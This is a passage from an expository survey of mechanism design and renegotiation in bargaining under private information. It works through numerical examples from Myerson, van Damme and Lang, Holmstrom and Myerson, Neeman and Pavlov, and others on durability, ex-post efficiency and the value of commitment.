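Traders who foresee this will not report honestly. If they still reopen talks based on the reported values, there is an equilibrium in which each weak trader claims to be strong with probability 4/15. Many sales now fail because both traders have claimed to be strong, so their reports give no reason to reopen talks. The probability of losing a worthwhile sale rises from about 8% to 15%, and each trader's expected profit before learning their type falls from $16.67 to $15.28. Both would be better off if they could rule out renegotiation in advance,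 although each would agree to it when the time came.

### What a failed sale reveals

These figures depend on the reports being public. Myerson's mediator hears each report in confidence and could announce only whether there is a sale and at what price. The traders would then have to infer the rest.

Two weak traders always trade, so a weak seller who hears "no sale" is certain that the buyer is strong. A strong seller learns less. He never trades with a strong buyer, and his sale to a weak buyer fails with probability 1/6. After "no sale", the probability he gives to a weak buyer is

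(½ · 1/6) / (½ · 1/6 + ½ · 1) = 1/7.

The buyer's inferences mirror the seller's. If a weak seller and a strong buyer fail to trade, the seller knows that they have missed a gain of 20 dollars, while the buyer thinks it six times as likely that there was no gain to miss as that there was one. Only the seller knows that another outcome would be better for both.

The weak seller still wants to reopen the talks and can do so by offering a price below 20 dollars. But the buyer must then decide what to infer about him from the offer and whether a better one will follow. Renegotiation is itself bargaining under private information, and the parties have the same reasons to mislead each other as before.

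Keeping the reports secret helps protect the mechanism only if something else discourages weak traders from admitting their weakness. Suppose a weak trader could always reopen talks by admitting weakness and would get half of the gain. An honest weak seller would expect 34.17 dollars, the same as when reports are public. But a weak seller who had claimed to be strong could wait to see whether the buyer came forward. If she is weak, she comes forward and pays 90 dollars. If she stays silent, he concludes that she is strong, admits his own weakness and sells to her at 10 dollars. His expected profit is 45.83 dollars, which is 5 dollars more than a liar gets when reports are public.

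In Van Damme and Lang's own model, secrecy gives even less protection, because both players know from the start that disagreement is inefficient. In one of their examples, two players must decide which of them gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they disagree. Their attitudes to risk are private, but it is common knowledge that both prefer an even chance of the dollar to a sure 25 cents. If the mechanism selects disagreement, either player can propose a coin toss and know, without learning the other's type, that both would gain.

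The prospect of that coin toss can remove the incentive for honesty. Suppose player 1 values the dollar at 1, nothing at 0, and the sure 25 cents from disagreement at 0.4 if risk-averse or 0.25 if risk-neutral. The mechanism lets player 1 choose between a coin toss for the dollar, worth 0.5, and a gamble with a 35% chance of winning the dollar, a 15% chance of losing it to player 2 and a 50% chance of disagreement. The gamble is worth 0.55 to the risk-averse type and 0.475 to the risk-neutral type, so only the risk-averse type chooses it. But if the players replace every disagreement with a coin toss, the gamble becomes worth 0.6 to both types, and both choose it.

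### Myerson's strike example

Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, acknowledges the difficulty in a passage that van Damme and Lang quote. He considers a firm that knows how much it can afford to pay and a union that does not. An incentive efficient mechanism may include a strike if the firm says it can afford little. But Myerson observes that once the strike starts, the union knows that the firm can afford little, and both sides would then prefer to settle at a low wage. It is hard to see how they could commit to a strike of any length.

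To see why the length of the strike matters, suppose a contract covers ten weeks and the firm earns either 10,000 or 4,000 dollars a week before wages. The union will accept wages of 6,000 dollars a week immediately or 3,000 a week after a five-week strike. The richer firm makes 40,000 dollars by settling at once and 35,000 by enduring the strike, so it settles. The poorer firm would lose money at the higher wage, so it takes the strike and makes 5,000 dollars.

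Once the strike starts, the union knows that the firm is poor. Settling immediately at the lower wage would double what both sides earn over the ten weeks. But if the richer firm expects the union to settle on the first day, it can also refuse the higher wage and will make almost 70,000 dollars. The threat of a strike therefore keeps the richer firm honest only if the strike continues after the union has learned that the firm is poor.

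Inefficient mechanisms are harder to defend in this case than in the sale with a confidential mediator. The mediator can announce "no sale" without revealing which of several pairs of types the parties have, but a strike that only the poorer firm would accept reveals the firm's type completely.

### The defence that reopening talks looks weak

Van Damme and Lang called Myerson's 1984 reply "somewhat philosophical" and were not fully convinced by it. Myerson gives a more concrete defence in his Nobel lecture, where he assumes that the traders follow the mediator's recommendation as long as neither loses by the trade. He adds in a footnote that a more advanced treatment could justify this assumption. If either trader made a new offer after hearing the recommendation, the other would take it as evidence that this trader was weak and would soon concede all the gains from trade.

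Suppose a weak seller hears "no sale", knows that the buyer values the object at 20 dollars, and offers it to her for 15. A strong seller would never do that, so the buyer concludes that he is weak. She would make 5 dollars by accepting, but she refuses because she expects him to lower his price almost to zero if she waits. If the seller foresees this, he gains nothing by making the offer. A weak seller who has lied cannot count on a weak buyer to reveal herself either, because she fears the same response. If both traders stay silent after "no sale", honesty and lying are again worth 33.33 dollars each, and the q = 5/6 mechanism still works.

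One of van Damme and Lang's own premises, that the parties lose little by talking further, supports the defence. If the premise holds, a buyer can refuse an offer and wait for the next. No offer is then final, and a trader who has admitted weakness cannot credibly stop at half of the gain.

The argument is less persuasive when a strong trader reopens the talks. Suppose a strong seller hears "no sale" and asks for 90 dollars, hoping that the buyer is weak. A weak buyer would gain 10 dollars by accepting. She has good reason to think that he is strong, because two honest weak traders would already have traded. She would refuse only if she suspected that he was a weak seller who had lied to the mediator. A weak seller might have lied, since he does as well by lying as by telling the truth, but the offer doesn't prove that he did.

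*Alternating-offer bargaining* (2018) studies this kind of suspicion in bargaining through offers and counter-offers, and calls it "optimistic conjectures". If a seller departs from the expected course of play, every type of buyer becomes certain that the seller is the type with the lowest value. Bargaining can then continue in an equilibrium where, as the time between offers shrinks, the seller gets the smallest share of the gains he could get in any equilibrium from that point on. Rational players can therefore maintain the suspicion that Myerson relies on.

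But the same suspicion can sustain many other outcomes. The 2018 paper finds a variety of them even when the traders' values are almost perfectly correlated, so that each trader has a very good idea of the other's. The defence therefore shows that an inefficient mechanism can survive renegotiation, but not that it will. If the buyer were not suspicious of a new offer, weak traders would come forward and the mechanism would unravel as before.

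The defence also depends on who makes the new proposal. In the strike example, the union has no private information to reveal, so it can propose the lower wage on the first day without risk of appearing weak. In the sale, the mediator could ask each trader in confidence whether they would accept a certain price, and announce a deal only if both say yes. A trader who agrees then reveals nothing if the other refuses. This confidentiality is a common reason for using mediators, and it would let weak traders reopen talks without the penalty that was supposed to keep them silent.

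Van Damme and Lang say that efficiency is very desirable however one resolves the issue. They do not answer Myerson point by point, but study what efficiency implies in a setting where it is always attainable. That setting also makes the signalling defence less natural. When the players in the dollar example have disagreed, every type of both players would gain from a coin toss, so proposing one is poor evidence of weakness. The other player could still take the proposal as a sign of weakness and hold out for better odds, even though a strong player would also have had good reason to make it.

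### Whether the parties find the better deal

The parties also have to find renegotiation worth its costs. Anderlini and Felli trace the usual presumption to the Coase theorem, under which fully informed, rational people exploit all gains from trade unless something restricts their bargaining. They study bargaining in which the parties can choose whether to incur the costs of negotiating.

When information is private, even a small cost of reopening talks matters. After "no sale", a weak seller is certain that a deal at the midpoint would bring him 10 dollars. A strong seller sees only a one-in-seven chance of the same gain, so he values the attempt at 1.43 dollars. If reopening the talks costs two dollars, weak sellers may still try, but strong ones will not. The buyer then has good reason to think that any seller who reopens the talks is weak, which supports Myerson's defence.

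Agreement can also be delayed when neither side has private information. *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* models wage negotiations in which a union decides in each period whether to strike. Both sides are rational and know everything relevant, yet in some equilibria the union strikes for several periods before they agree. These delays are possible because a side that tries to settle early may trigger a switch to another equilibrium that it likes less. Other equilibria have no strikes, so the model shows only that informed parties may waste gains, even when they know about a better deal.

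An unreliable renegotiation process leaves some room for inefficient mechanisms. Return to the sale with public reports, and suppose that an attempt to reopen a failed sale at the midpoint succeeds with probability r. If the mediator keeps the original prices of 20 and 80 dollars, a weak trader will be honest if

30q + 40r(1 − q) ≤ 25.

With r = 0, this gives the familiar limit of q = 5/6. With r = 1/2, the mediator can still induce honesty by reducing q to 1/2. Half of the sales between a weak and a strong trader then go through at once, and half of the others go through after renegotiation, so three quarters take place in the end, compared with five sixths without renegotiation. At r = 5/8, the mediator can keep weak traders honest only by never recommending a sale between a weak and a strong trader, and above 5/8 even that fails.

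The argument for ex-post efficiency therefore holds even if renegotiation sometimes fails. In this example, it holds if the parties can rescue more than five in eight of the sales that the mediator has deliberately let fail. Below that level, the mediator can offset renegotiation by letting more sales fail, which leaves the traders worse off.

### Why unstable mechanisms need not give way to efficient outcomes

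Van Damme and Lang conclude that inefficient mechanisms are unstable. But if no ex-post efficient mechanism is available, it does not follow that parties who can renegotiate will reach efficient outcomes.

The first reports, the mediator's announcement and any later offers together form one long bargaining procedure. By the revelation principle, any outcome of that procedure could also be reached by an incentive-compatible mechanism. In Myerson's example, every such mechanism loses a worthwhile sale with probability at least 1/12. Renegotiation can change which sales fail, but it cannot reduce that probability below 1/12, and reopening talks at the midpoint raised it to 15%.

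The same reasoning applies to the sales covered by Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere give the general condition in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*: with independent private values, the parties can attain ex-post efficiency only if it is common knowledge that there are gains from trade. The exceptions, such as Myerson's example with the ownership reversed, involve gaps between the possible values. If the traders are unsure whether they should trade at all, more opportunities to talk do not remove the obstacle.

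The strike example shows how the inefficiency can persist. The union gives in on the first day because it is certain that the firm is poor. But if richer firms expect the union to give in, they will refuse the higher wage too, and the start of a strike will no longer prove that the firm is poor. Without that proof, the union has a reason to hold out, so strikes may still occur, although they will not follow the original plan.

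In van Damme and Lang's model, the players have a better alternative to an inefficient mechanism because some fixed agreement is acceptable to every type. In the dollar example, this agreement is the coin toss. Players who reject an inefficient mechanism can adopt the coin toss, and neither can then propose a change that the other would accept. Inefficient mechanisms can therefore be unstable in this model, and outcomes can be efficient. But many other mechanisms are also efficient, so the argument does not determine which one the players will choose.

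Applied to the sale, the argument could rule out every mechanism. Vartiainen (2014) starts from this problem in *Mechanism Design without Commitment; General Solution and Application to Bilateral Bargaining*. He cites a result of Zvika Neeman and Gregory Pavlov that, if each party's value depends only on its own information, only ex-post efficient mechanisms pass the usual test of resistance to renegotiation. No mechanism passes in a sale of the Myerson–Satterthwaite kind, yet the traders must end up with some outcome, even if it is no sale.

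Vartiainen objects that the usual test is too strict because it allows any alternative to displace the original mechanism, including one that the parties would then renegotiate. In his model, a planner who cannot commit may redesign the mechanism any number of times, and each replacement must meet the same standard as the mechanism it replaces. The planner also controls what the parties learn from their reports. He shows that a consistent plan always exists if the parties have finitely many types and redesign has an arbitrarily small cost.

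Applying this to bilateral trade, he finds that the planner can carry out the best incentive-compatible mechanism without commitment, even though it sometimes ends inefficiently without a trade. The planner does this by giving the traders an intermediate amount of information, so that after a failed sale they still think it possible that both values are high, that both are low, or that the buyer's is high and the seller's low. They know that a beneficial sale may remain, but any new mechanism would have to prevent trade when the two values are equally high or equally low, and they could not commit to that either.

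Vartiainen therefore rejects the claim that lack of commitment implies ex-post efficiency, at least for a sale in which a planner controls the flow of information. His result depends on that control, because if the traders could compare their reports directly, they would know exactly which sales had failed and could reopen them, as in the midpoint calculation.

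## Formal tests of whether a mechanism survives renegotiation

Whether a mechanism survives renegotiation depends on when the parties can reopen it and what they know by then. Van Damme and Lang distinguish four moments after which the parties might renegotiate. First, each party learns its own type. After the reports, the parties learn which lottery over outcomes the mechanism prescribes, such as a coin toss between two agreements. Then they see which outcome the lottery has drawn. Finally, they learn each other's types. A mechanism that survives renegotiation at one of these moments can fail at another.

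### Durability

Holmstrom and Myerson's main test applies when the players know their own types but have not yet reported them. Suppose they are about to use a mechanism μ and somebody proposes an alternative, ν. Both players vote simultaneously, and they use ν if both vote for it and μ otherwise. Before making their reports, they learn only which mechanism was chosen.

The mechanism μ is *durable* if, for every alternative ν, this vote has an equilibrium with three properties:

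- No pair of types ever votes unanimously for ν. If rᵢ(tᵢ) is the probability that type tᵢ votes for ν, then r₁(t₁) · r₂(t₂) = 0 for every pair.
- Players who end up using μ have learned nothing about each other from the vote.
- They report honestly in μ, however they voted.

A player who expects the other to vote against every change loses nothing by doing the same. If equilibria with such votes were allowed, every incentive-compatible mechanism would pass the test. Van Damme and Lang therefore rule out equilibria in which a type votes to keep the mechanism μ although it would do better under the alternative ν. The test is still lenient, because it requires only one equilibrium in which each alternative fails, even if the alternative wins in others.

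### An incentive efficient mechanism that loses the vote

Holmstrom and Myerson show by example that the players may unanimously reject an incentive efficient mechanism in favor of an alternative. This can happen even though no incentive-compatible alternative is better for every type, because only the players' actual types vote, and the types that would lose from the change may not be among them.

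A case with two partners shows how this can happen. They must choose a small, medium or large project. The first partner is either cautious or bold, the second is either flexible or fragile, and all four combinations are equally likely. The projects are worth the following to each type:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partner, cautious | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First partner, bold | 0 | 3 | 8 |
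| Second partner, flexible | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second partner, fragile | 2 | 1 | −8 |

To maximise their total payoff, the partners should choose the small project if the first partner is cautious. If the first is bold, they should choose the large project when the second is flexible and the medium project when the second is fragile. But a flexible partner would then claim to be fragile, because doing so gives an average payoff of 1.5 instead of 1. The best incentive-compatible mechanism prevents this by replacing the small project with the medium one when the first partner is cautious and the second claims to be fragile. A flexible partner then expects 1 from either claim. The partners' total expected payoff is 4.5, the most that any incentive-compatible mechanism can achieve, so the mechanism is both ex-ante and interim incentive efficient.

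Now somebody proposes that the partners always choose the small project. A cautious first partner votes for the change because it would get 2 instead of an expected 1.5. The second partner also votes for it because it likes the small project best whatever its type. Only a bold first partner would object, so the vote is unanimous when the first partner is cautious, and the mechanism is not durable.

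The vote does damage even when the proposal fails. Since only a bold partner votes against it, the second partner learns that the first is bold. If the second partner is flexible, they then know that honesty will lead to the large project, worth 0 to them, so they claim to be fragile to get the medium one, worth 1. A bold partner's expected payoff falls from 5.5 to 3, and the total, averaged over all four combinations, falls from 4.5 to 4. This is why the definition of durability also requires that the players learn nothing from the vote and remain honest.

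Holmstrom and Myerson prove that some mechanisms are both efficient and durable. In the partners' case, one such mechanism always chooses the small project if the first partner is cautious. If the first partner is bold, it chooses the medium project when the second is fragile, and picks between small and large by coin toss when the second is flexible. Honesty is then a best reply whatever either partner learns about the other, including anything learned from a vote. Each partner can secure what the mechanism already offers by voting against any proposal, so an equilibrium of the vote must give every type at least that much. Because the mechanism is interim incentive efficient, no type can get more without another getting less, and nobody has a reason to vote for a change. This durability reduces the partners' total expected payoff from 4.5 to 4.25.

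Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, reconsiders the problem with more attention to when the parties commit to a mechanism.

### Durability and ex-post efficiency

A durable mechanism can also waste gains that both players know about. In an example from van Damme and Lang, two players choose between two agreements. Each player's favourite is worth 1 to that player and 0 to the other. Disagreement is worth 0.4 to a strong player and 0.2 to a weak one, and each player is independently weak with probability 0.9. The mechanism offers player 2 a lottery that selects player 1's favourite with probability 0.8 and player 2's with probability 0.2. The lottery is worth 0.2 to player 2, so a weak player 2 accepts it, but a strong one refuses and the players end in disagreement.

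Player 1 expects 0.74 if weak and 0.76 if strong. To get a strong player 2 to accept as well, player 1 would have to offer a 0.4 chance, leaving player 1 only 0.6. The 0.8 to 0.2 offer is therefore the best mechanism for player 1, whatever player 1's type. Because no alternative would make player 1 better off, none can win a unanimous vote, so the mechanism is durable. Yet the players still disagree one time in ten, even though a coin toss would be worth 0.5 to each.

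Conversely, an ex-post efficient mechanism may not be durable. The mechanism that chooses between the players' favourites according to whether their reports match gives every type 0.5, and everyone would vote to replace it with the compromise worth 0.7. Unlike the partners' mechanism, the original mechanism is not incentive efficient.

This second failure requires a Pareto frontier that bends outward. Van Damme and Lang show that every ex-post efficient mechanism is durable if the frontier is linear. The players' payoffs then add up to the same total, so one player can gain from an alternative only at the other's expense.

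### A vote on the lottery

The players can next renegotiate when they know which lottery the mechanism prescribes but not which outcome it will draw. In van Damme and Lang's model, both players know what every agreement is worth to each of them. They can therefore both see that something else would be better if the lottery gives a payoff pair below the Pareto frontier, whereas any change from a pair on the frontier would make one of them worse off. A mechanism therefore survives at this stage if its lotteries are efficient.

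Van Damme and Lang describe the relationship differently. In one footnote they treat renegotiation-proofness at this moment as equivalent to durability, and in another they say only that it implies durability. They prove neither statement, and their examples count against both. The 0.8 to 0.2 offer is durable, but if player 2 refuses it, the mechanism prescribes certain disagreement, which both players would vote to replace. The matching-reports mechanism is not durable, but it always prescribes one player's favourite outcome with certainty, so that player would veto any change at this moment.

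### Ex-post durability

Once the lottery has drawn an outcome a, the players can learn something about each other from it. A player of type tᵢ now thinks the other's type is tⱼ with a probability proportional to

f(tⱼ | tᵢ) · μ(a | tᵢ, tⱼ),

where μ(a | tᵢ, tⱼ) is the probability that the mechanism selects a for those two types. If the 0.8 to 0.2 offer ends in disagreement, for example, player 1 can be sure that player 2 is strong.

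Holmstrom and Myerson's second test treats the selected outcome as a new mechanism that always produces that outcome. The original mechanism is *ex-post durable* if, for every outcome it might select, this constant mechanism is durable under the players' updated beliefs. According to van Damme and Lang, Holmstrom and Myerson thought this "seems to be a very strong requirement" and did not know which economies had a mechanism that could meet it.

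Van Damme and Lang (2022) identify one such class: problems in which both players know from the start that disagreement is inefficient. In these problems, an ex-post durable mechanism always exists, and ex-post durability is equivalent to ex-post efficiency. If a mechanism selects disagreement, every type of both players will vote for an agreement that they all know to be better. If it selects an efficient agreement, any alternative will be worse for one of the players, who will veto it. This formally supports the argument that players who can renegotiate need ex-post efficiency, at least for this class of problems.

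Ex-post durability and ex-post efficiency can differ when the frontier bends outward. Suppose a mechanism always tosses a coin between the players' favourite outcomes, although a compromise worth 0.7 to each is available. The mechanism is ex-post durable because the winner of the toss will refuse to change the outcome. But the toss is worth only 0.5 to each player, so the mechanism is not ex-post efficient if efficiency is judged before the coin lands. The two notions coincide if efficiency is judged after the coin lands, or if the frontier is linear, since the toss is then efficient too.

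Neither durability nor ex-post durability implies the other. The 0.8 to 0.2 offer is durable but not ex-post durable, because both players would vote for a coin toss after a refusal. The matching-reports mechanism is ex-post durable but not durable.

### Posterior efficiency

Forges (1994), in *A Note On Pareto-optimality in Differential Information Economies*, defines a mechanism as *posterior efficient* if, after any of its outcomes, no feasible mechanism can improve on the players' expected utilities, given what they have learned from that outcome.

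If a mechanism's outcomes reveal nothing, as when it always selects the same compromise, the players know only what they knew at the interim stage. Forges shows that such a mechanism is posterior efficient exactly when it is interim incentive efficient. If the outcomes reveal all types, posterior efficiency is the same as ex-post efficiency. Myerson's strike, for example, reveals the firm's type and is not ex-post efficient, so it is not posterior efficient.

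A related test is whether each player's message is still optimal given what the other's message has revealed. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont use this test to study mechanisms with public messages in *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem* (1987). The best mechanism for Myerson's sale would fail it because that mechanism depends on the traders reporting in confidence.

### Ex-post renegotiation-proofness

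Posterior efficiency concerns only whether the players would change an outcome that follows from equilibrium play. It does not ask whether they would play differently if they expected to renegotiate. Neeman and Pavlov (2013), in *Ex post renegotiation-proof mechanism design*, include both questions. An equilibrium of a mechanism is *ex-post renegotiation-proof* if

- the players cannot renegotiate any outcome that it produces, and
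- no player can gain by departing from it and then renegotiating the result.

An auction that Garratt and Tröger analysed illustrates the second condition. Two bidders compete for an object that only one of them values. The higher bidder wins and pays the amount bid. Without resale, both bid zero and the bidder who values the object always gets it. That outcome is efficient, so there is nothing to renegotiate. But if resale is possible, the other bidder can bid slightly more than zero, win, and sell the object to the one who values it. The efficient outcome is then no longer an equilibrium, and the equilibrium that replaces it is inefficient.

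Neeman and Pavlov let the players share information while they renegotiate and choose a new outcome based on what they share. The players must have a reason to share information honestly, and nobody may end up preferring the old outcome to the new one, given everything revealed by then. The mechanism has to survive every renegotiation procedure that meets these two conditions.

Other researchers usually assume that the designer can predict how the parties will renegotiate and can build the result into the original contract. Neeman and Pavlov consider a designer who does not know who will make proposals, how the parties will communicate or how they will share the gains. A mechanism that keeps its original form in many circumstances must withstand many renegotiation procedures, so they see their work as a theory of stable institutions. In a setting where no mechanism passes the test, one should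 not expect to find an institution whose rules last.

This strictness restores ex-post efficiency as a requirement. Suppose each player knows what every outcome is worth to itself, and the mechanism has selected an inefficient one. Some other outcome would then make both players better off, and if a neutral party happens to propose it, both will accept without having to learn anything about each other.

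This reasoning fails if one player's value depends on what the other knows. Neeman and Pavlov give an example in which only the seller knows whether a good's quality is low or high, and the two are equally likely. A low-quality good is worth 1 to the seller and nothing to the buyer. A high-quality good is worth 1.5 to the seller and 2 to the buyer. A seller of a high-quality good needs a price of at least 1.5, but a seller of a low-quality good would accept that price too. The buyer would refuse to pay it, because the good would be worth only 1 to the buyer on average. A mechanism that prescribes no trade therefore survives renegotiation, even though trade would be efficient when quality is high.

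### Which allocations survive when the parties can pay each other

The second condition restricts the payments as well as the decision. In another of Neeman and Pavlov's examples, a good is worth 1 to the seller and either 0 or 2 to the buyer. Both parties know the buyer's value, but the mechanism must rely on the buyer's report. It transfers the good at a fixed price if the buyer reports 2, and there is no sale or payment if the buyer reports 0. Without renegotiation, the buyer will report honestly at any price between 0 and 2.

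With renegotiation, only a price of 1 works. At a price of 1.5, a buyer who values the good at 2 can report 0 and then offer the seller 1.1 for it. At a price of 0.5, a buyer who values it at 0 can report 2, buy the good and sell it back for 0.9. At a price of 1, the seller makes no profit or loss from a sale, so the buyer's report cannot affect the seller's payoff and the buyer has nothing to gain by lying and renegotiating.

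When each party's type is private and independent of the others', a similar condition can hold on average. A *Groves in expectations* allocation, named after the economist Theodore Groves, always takes the decision with the highest total value. Player i receives a payment whose expected amount, given its type, is

E[tᵢ] = E[the others' total value from the decision] + Hᵢ,

where Hᵢ is a constant. A negative payment means that the player pays. The player therefore expects the whole value of the decision, its own share included, plus a constant. The allocation is *budget-balanced* if the payments always add up to zero, so that no outsider puts money in or takes any out. The other players' total payoff is then, on average, the same whatever player i reports. Lying cannot reduce what player i must leave them when they renegotiate, and renegotiation cannot produce more than the efficient total.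 Neeman and Pavlov prove that every such allocation can pass their test, whatever the number of players.

Myerson's sale shows how demanding this is. Suppose every worthwhile sale goes ahead, at 50 dollars between two weak traders and otherwise at a price that gives the weak trader a profit of y dollars. Without renegotiation, honesty requires y ≥ 25. Now suppose that a weak seller can lie and then renegotiate on the best possible terms. If he claims to be strong, he sells to a weak buyer at 100 − y dollars. His sale to a strong buyer fails, but he can reopen the talks and sell to her for as much as 20. Honesty is a best reply if

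½ · 50 + ½y ≥ ½(100 − y) + ½ · 20, which simplifies to y ≥ 35.

A higher y tempts strong traders to lie. A strong seller who claims to be weak must sell to a weak buyer at 50 dollars, a loss of 30. But he also sells to a strong buyer at y dollars and can buy the object back for as little as 20. He will be honest if

½(20 − y) ≥ ½(−30) + ½(y − 20), which simplifies to y ≤ 35.

The buyer's calculations are the same, so only y = 35 works. At that value, the buyer's profit averages 17.50 dollars over her two types whether the seller reports being weak or strong, which is the Groves property. But a strong trader loses 15 dollars in every sale, or 7.50 on average, and would rather stay out.

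No other mechanism avoids this problem, because full efficiency in this sale would need a subsidy. Neeman and Pavlov acknowledge that there may be no mechanism that passes their test once participation is voluntary.

They also prove a partial converse. If the outcome lets every player with private information work out all the others' types, only budget-balanced Groves in expectations allocations can pass. When some uncertainty remains, other allocations may also pass. Suppose the buyer's value is 0 or 3 and the seller's is 1 or 2, each with equal probability, and the buyer can choose to buy at a fixed price of 1.5. A buyer with a value of 3 earns 1.5 by buying. If she reports 0 and then reopens the talks, she can pay 2 for a certain sale or offer 1 and get the good half the time. Her expected profit is 1 either way, so she reports honestly. The mechanism survives because the seller's value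 remains private, although a seller with a value of 2 would lose by taking part.

### What a third player changes

Neeman and Pavlov show that every ex-post efficient allocation can pass their test when there are three or more players with suitably correlated types. A player's type then affects its beliefs about the others, so the mechanism can compare reports statistically and set payments that cost a player little on average if it is honest and a great deal if it lies. If the correlations are rich enough to distinguish the types in this way and to let the payments balance, the expected penalty can exceed anything a liar could gain by renegotiating.

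The case in which the players know each other's types shows why a third player helps. The mechanism can require two of them to report all the types and make both pay a large penalty to the third if their reports differ. Those two cannot undo the penalty by renegotiating, because the third player would have to agree to return the money. With only two players, differing reports do not reveal who has lied, and penalising both requires destroying something of value. Both would then agree to undo the penalty.

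Players may reject an allocation in a vote before they report their types, even if it would survive renegotiation after the outcome. *Renegotiation-proof Mechanism Design* (Neeman and Pavlov, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, finds that the earlier vote adds no further restriction if the players know each other's types, but probably adds one if types are private.

| Test | When the parties can renegotiate | What they know | What survives |
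|---|---|---|---|
| Durability | Before they report | Their own types | Some incentive efficient mechanisms but not all, including some that are ex-post inefficient |
| Vote on the lottery | After they learn which lottery applies | Their own types and what the lottery reveals | In van Damme and Lang's model, mechanisms with efficient lotteries |
| Ex-post durability | After the lottery draws an outcome | Their own types and what the outcome reveals | In the same model, mechanisms that select only efficient outcomes |
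| Posterior efficiency | After the outcome, but they do not plan for it | Their own types and what the outcome reveals | Interim incentive efficient mechanisms if outcomes reveal nothing, ex-post efficient ones if they reveal everything |
| Ex-post renegotiation-proofness | After the outcome, and they plan for it when they report | Their own types, what the outcome reveals and what they share while renegotiating | With independent private values and payments, essentially only budget-balanced Groves in expectations allocations |
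| Ex-post efficiency | After they learn all types | All types | Mechanisms whose outcomes cannot be improved for both players |

### Who proposes the change

Evans and Reiche (2013), in *Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*, object that such tests rely on a neutral third party to propose alternatives to the players. In practice, one of the players might make the proposal and would choose one that served its own interests.

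In one model, the seller's costs are public and the buyer privately knows how much the good is worth to her. A planner sets a schedule of quantities and payments, and the buyer chooses from it. The seller can then offer a new schedule, which the buyer can accept or reject in favor of keeping her original choice. If that choice revealed her type, the seller would use the new offer to take all the remaining gains, so she has a reason to understate how much she wants.

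In equilibrium, each type of buyer chooses at random among the quantities meant for lower types, so the seller learns only that her type is at least as high as her choice suggests. The seller can then do no better than offer the planner's schedule again, and this time the buyer picks the quantity meant for her true type. The outcome is the same as if both had been bound by the schedule from the start.

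Evans and Reiche show that a planner can implement a large class of quantity schedules even when the parties can renegotiate. The quantity must rise with the buyer's type, but not too steeply. The highest type must get the efficient quantity, and no type may get more than is efficient or less than the seller would have offered without a planner. Lower types may therefore get less than the efficient quantity, even after renegotiation.

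Such a schedule would fail Neeman and Pavlov's test, because a neutral party could suggest a larger quantity at a price that both the seller and one of these types would accept. The seller does not want to suggest it, since higher types might take the same offer and pay less than they otherwise would.

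## What commitment is worth and how parties might obtain it

Renegotiation can hurt both parties because it removes the inefficient outcomes that gave them a reason to report honestly. *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1992) studies this loss in bargains over several things at once, such as the pay, title and duties of a job. The parties in its model always reach a deal, but the deal may give each of them too much of what they value less.

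### A bad mix of goods as a deterrent

Two people, A and B, divide a stock of goods, and only A knows how much A wants each of them. They have already settled how much weight each person's interests should get, so their only problem is to make A report honestly. Pratt and Zeckhauser use food and sports gear as an illustration. In a simplified version with numbers, A is keen or lukewarm with equal probability, and the whole stock of each good is worth the following:

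| | Food | Gear |
|---|---|---|
| A, if keen | 14 | 13 |
| A, if lukewarm | 4 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 11 |

Their total payoff is highest if A gets everything when keen and nothing when lukewarm, but then A would always claim to be keen. The best incentive-compatible division gives A all the gear and no food if A reports being keen, and a quarter of the food if A reports being lukewarm. When lukewarm, A gets 1 from either report and so has no reason to lie. A's expected payoff is 7 and B's is 14.25.

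When A is keen, this division is wasteful. A has the gear and B has the food, but each would prefer what the other has, so a swap would give each of them 1 more. But gear is a useful reward for a keen A because a lukewarm A hardly wants it. If both expect to swap, a lukewarm A can claim to be keen and end up with all the food, which is worth 4.

Suppose they can't rule out such swaps and don't use lotteries. An efficient division gives a keen A gear only if A already has all the food, and a lukewarm A will be honest only if A gets at least as much food by being honest as by lying. The best A and B can then do is give A the same share of the food whatever A reports. If that share is three quarters, A expects 6.75 and B 13.5, which is worse for both than the 7 and 14.25 they expect from the wasteful division. A different share would help one at the other's expense, and no share would give both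 as much as the wasteful division does.

Pratt and Zeckhauser derive the distortion for any number of goods. After a report of "keen", the best division x maximises

u(x, keen) + λv(x) − μu(x, lukewarm),

where u is A's utility, v is B's utility from what is left, λ is the weight on B's interests and μ measures how strongly a lukewarm A is tempted to lie. The first two terms alone would lead to an efficient division. The third treats a lukewarm A's enjoyment of x as a cost, and so shifts x towards goods that a liar would value little. This shift is harmless only in the special case where the ratio of a keen A's marginal utility to a lukewarm A's is the same for every good. The division after a report of "lukewarm" stays efficient but becomes more generous to A.

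They conclude that the possibility of recontracting "would hurt matters further", and that ex-ante efficiency requires binding commitments against it. They compare the problem to Newcomb's paradox, in which a being predicts what a person will choose and fills a box or leaves it empty accordingly. By the time the person chooses, the contents can no longer change. Similarly, A reports honestly only because A expects no swap, but once A has reported, a swap can't affect the report, so there seems to be no reason to refuse it.

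### When the seller makes all the offers

Lack of commitment doesn't always hurt both sides. In 1972 Ronald Coase conjectured that a monopolist selling a durable good loses nearly all market power if it can't commit to future prices. In *Bargaining with Binary Private Information*, Dilmé (2024) proves a version of this *Coase conjecture* for one seller and a buyer with two possible values.

Suppose the seller is known to value an object at zero, and the buyer is equally likely to be weak, with a value of 100 dollars, or strong, with a value of 20 dollars. The seller names a price each period until the buyer accepts. Both value a dollar next period at 90 cents now.

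A seller who could commit to a single price would ask for 100 dollars and expect 50, since half of all buyers would accept. Without commitment, he would want to cut the price to 20 after a refusal, because only a strong buyer would have refused. A weak buyer foresees this and refuses too. To find out what he can charge, work backwards from the end:

- The price eventually falls to 20 dollars, which both types accept.
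- One period earlier, a weak buyer will pay up to 28 dollars, because a profit of 72 now is worth as much to her as 80 a period later. By asking for 28 instead of 20, the seller gains 8 dollars if she is weak and loses 2 through delay if she is strong. He therefore tries it only if the probability that she is weak is at least 1/5.
- In the period before that, she will pay up to 35.20 dollars, because a profit of 64.80 now is worth as much as 72 a period later.

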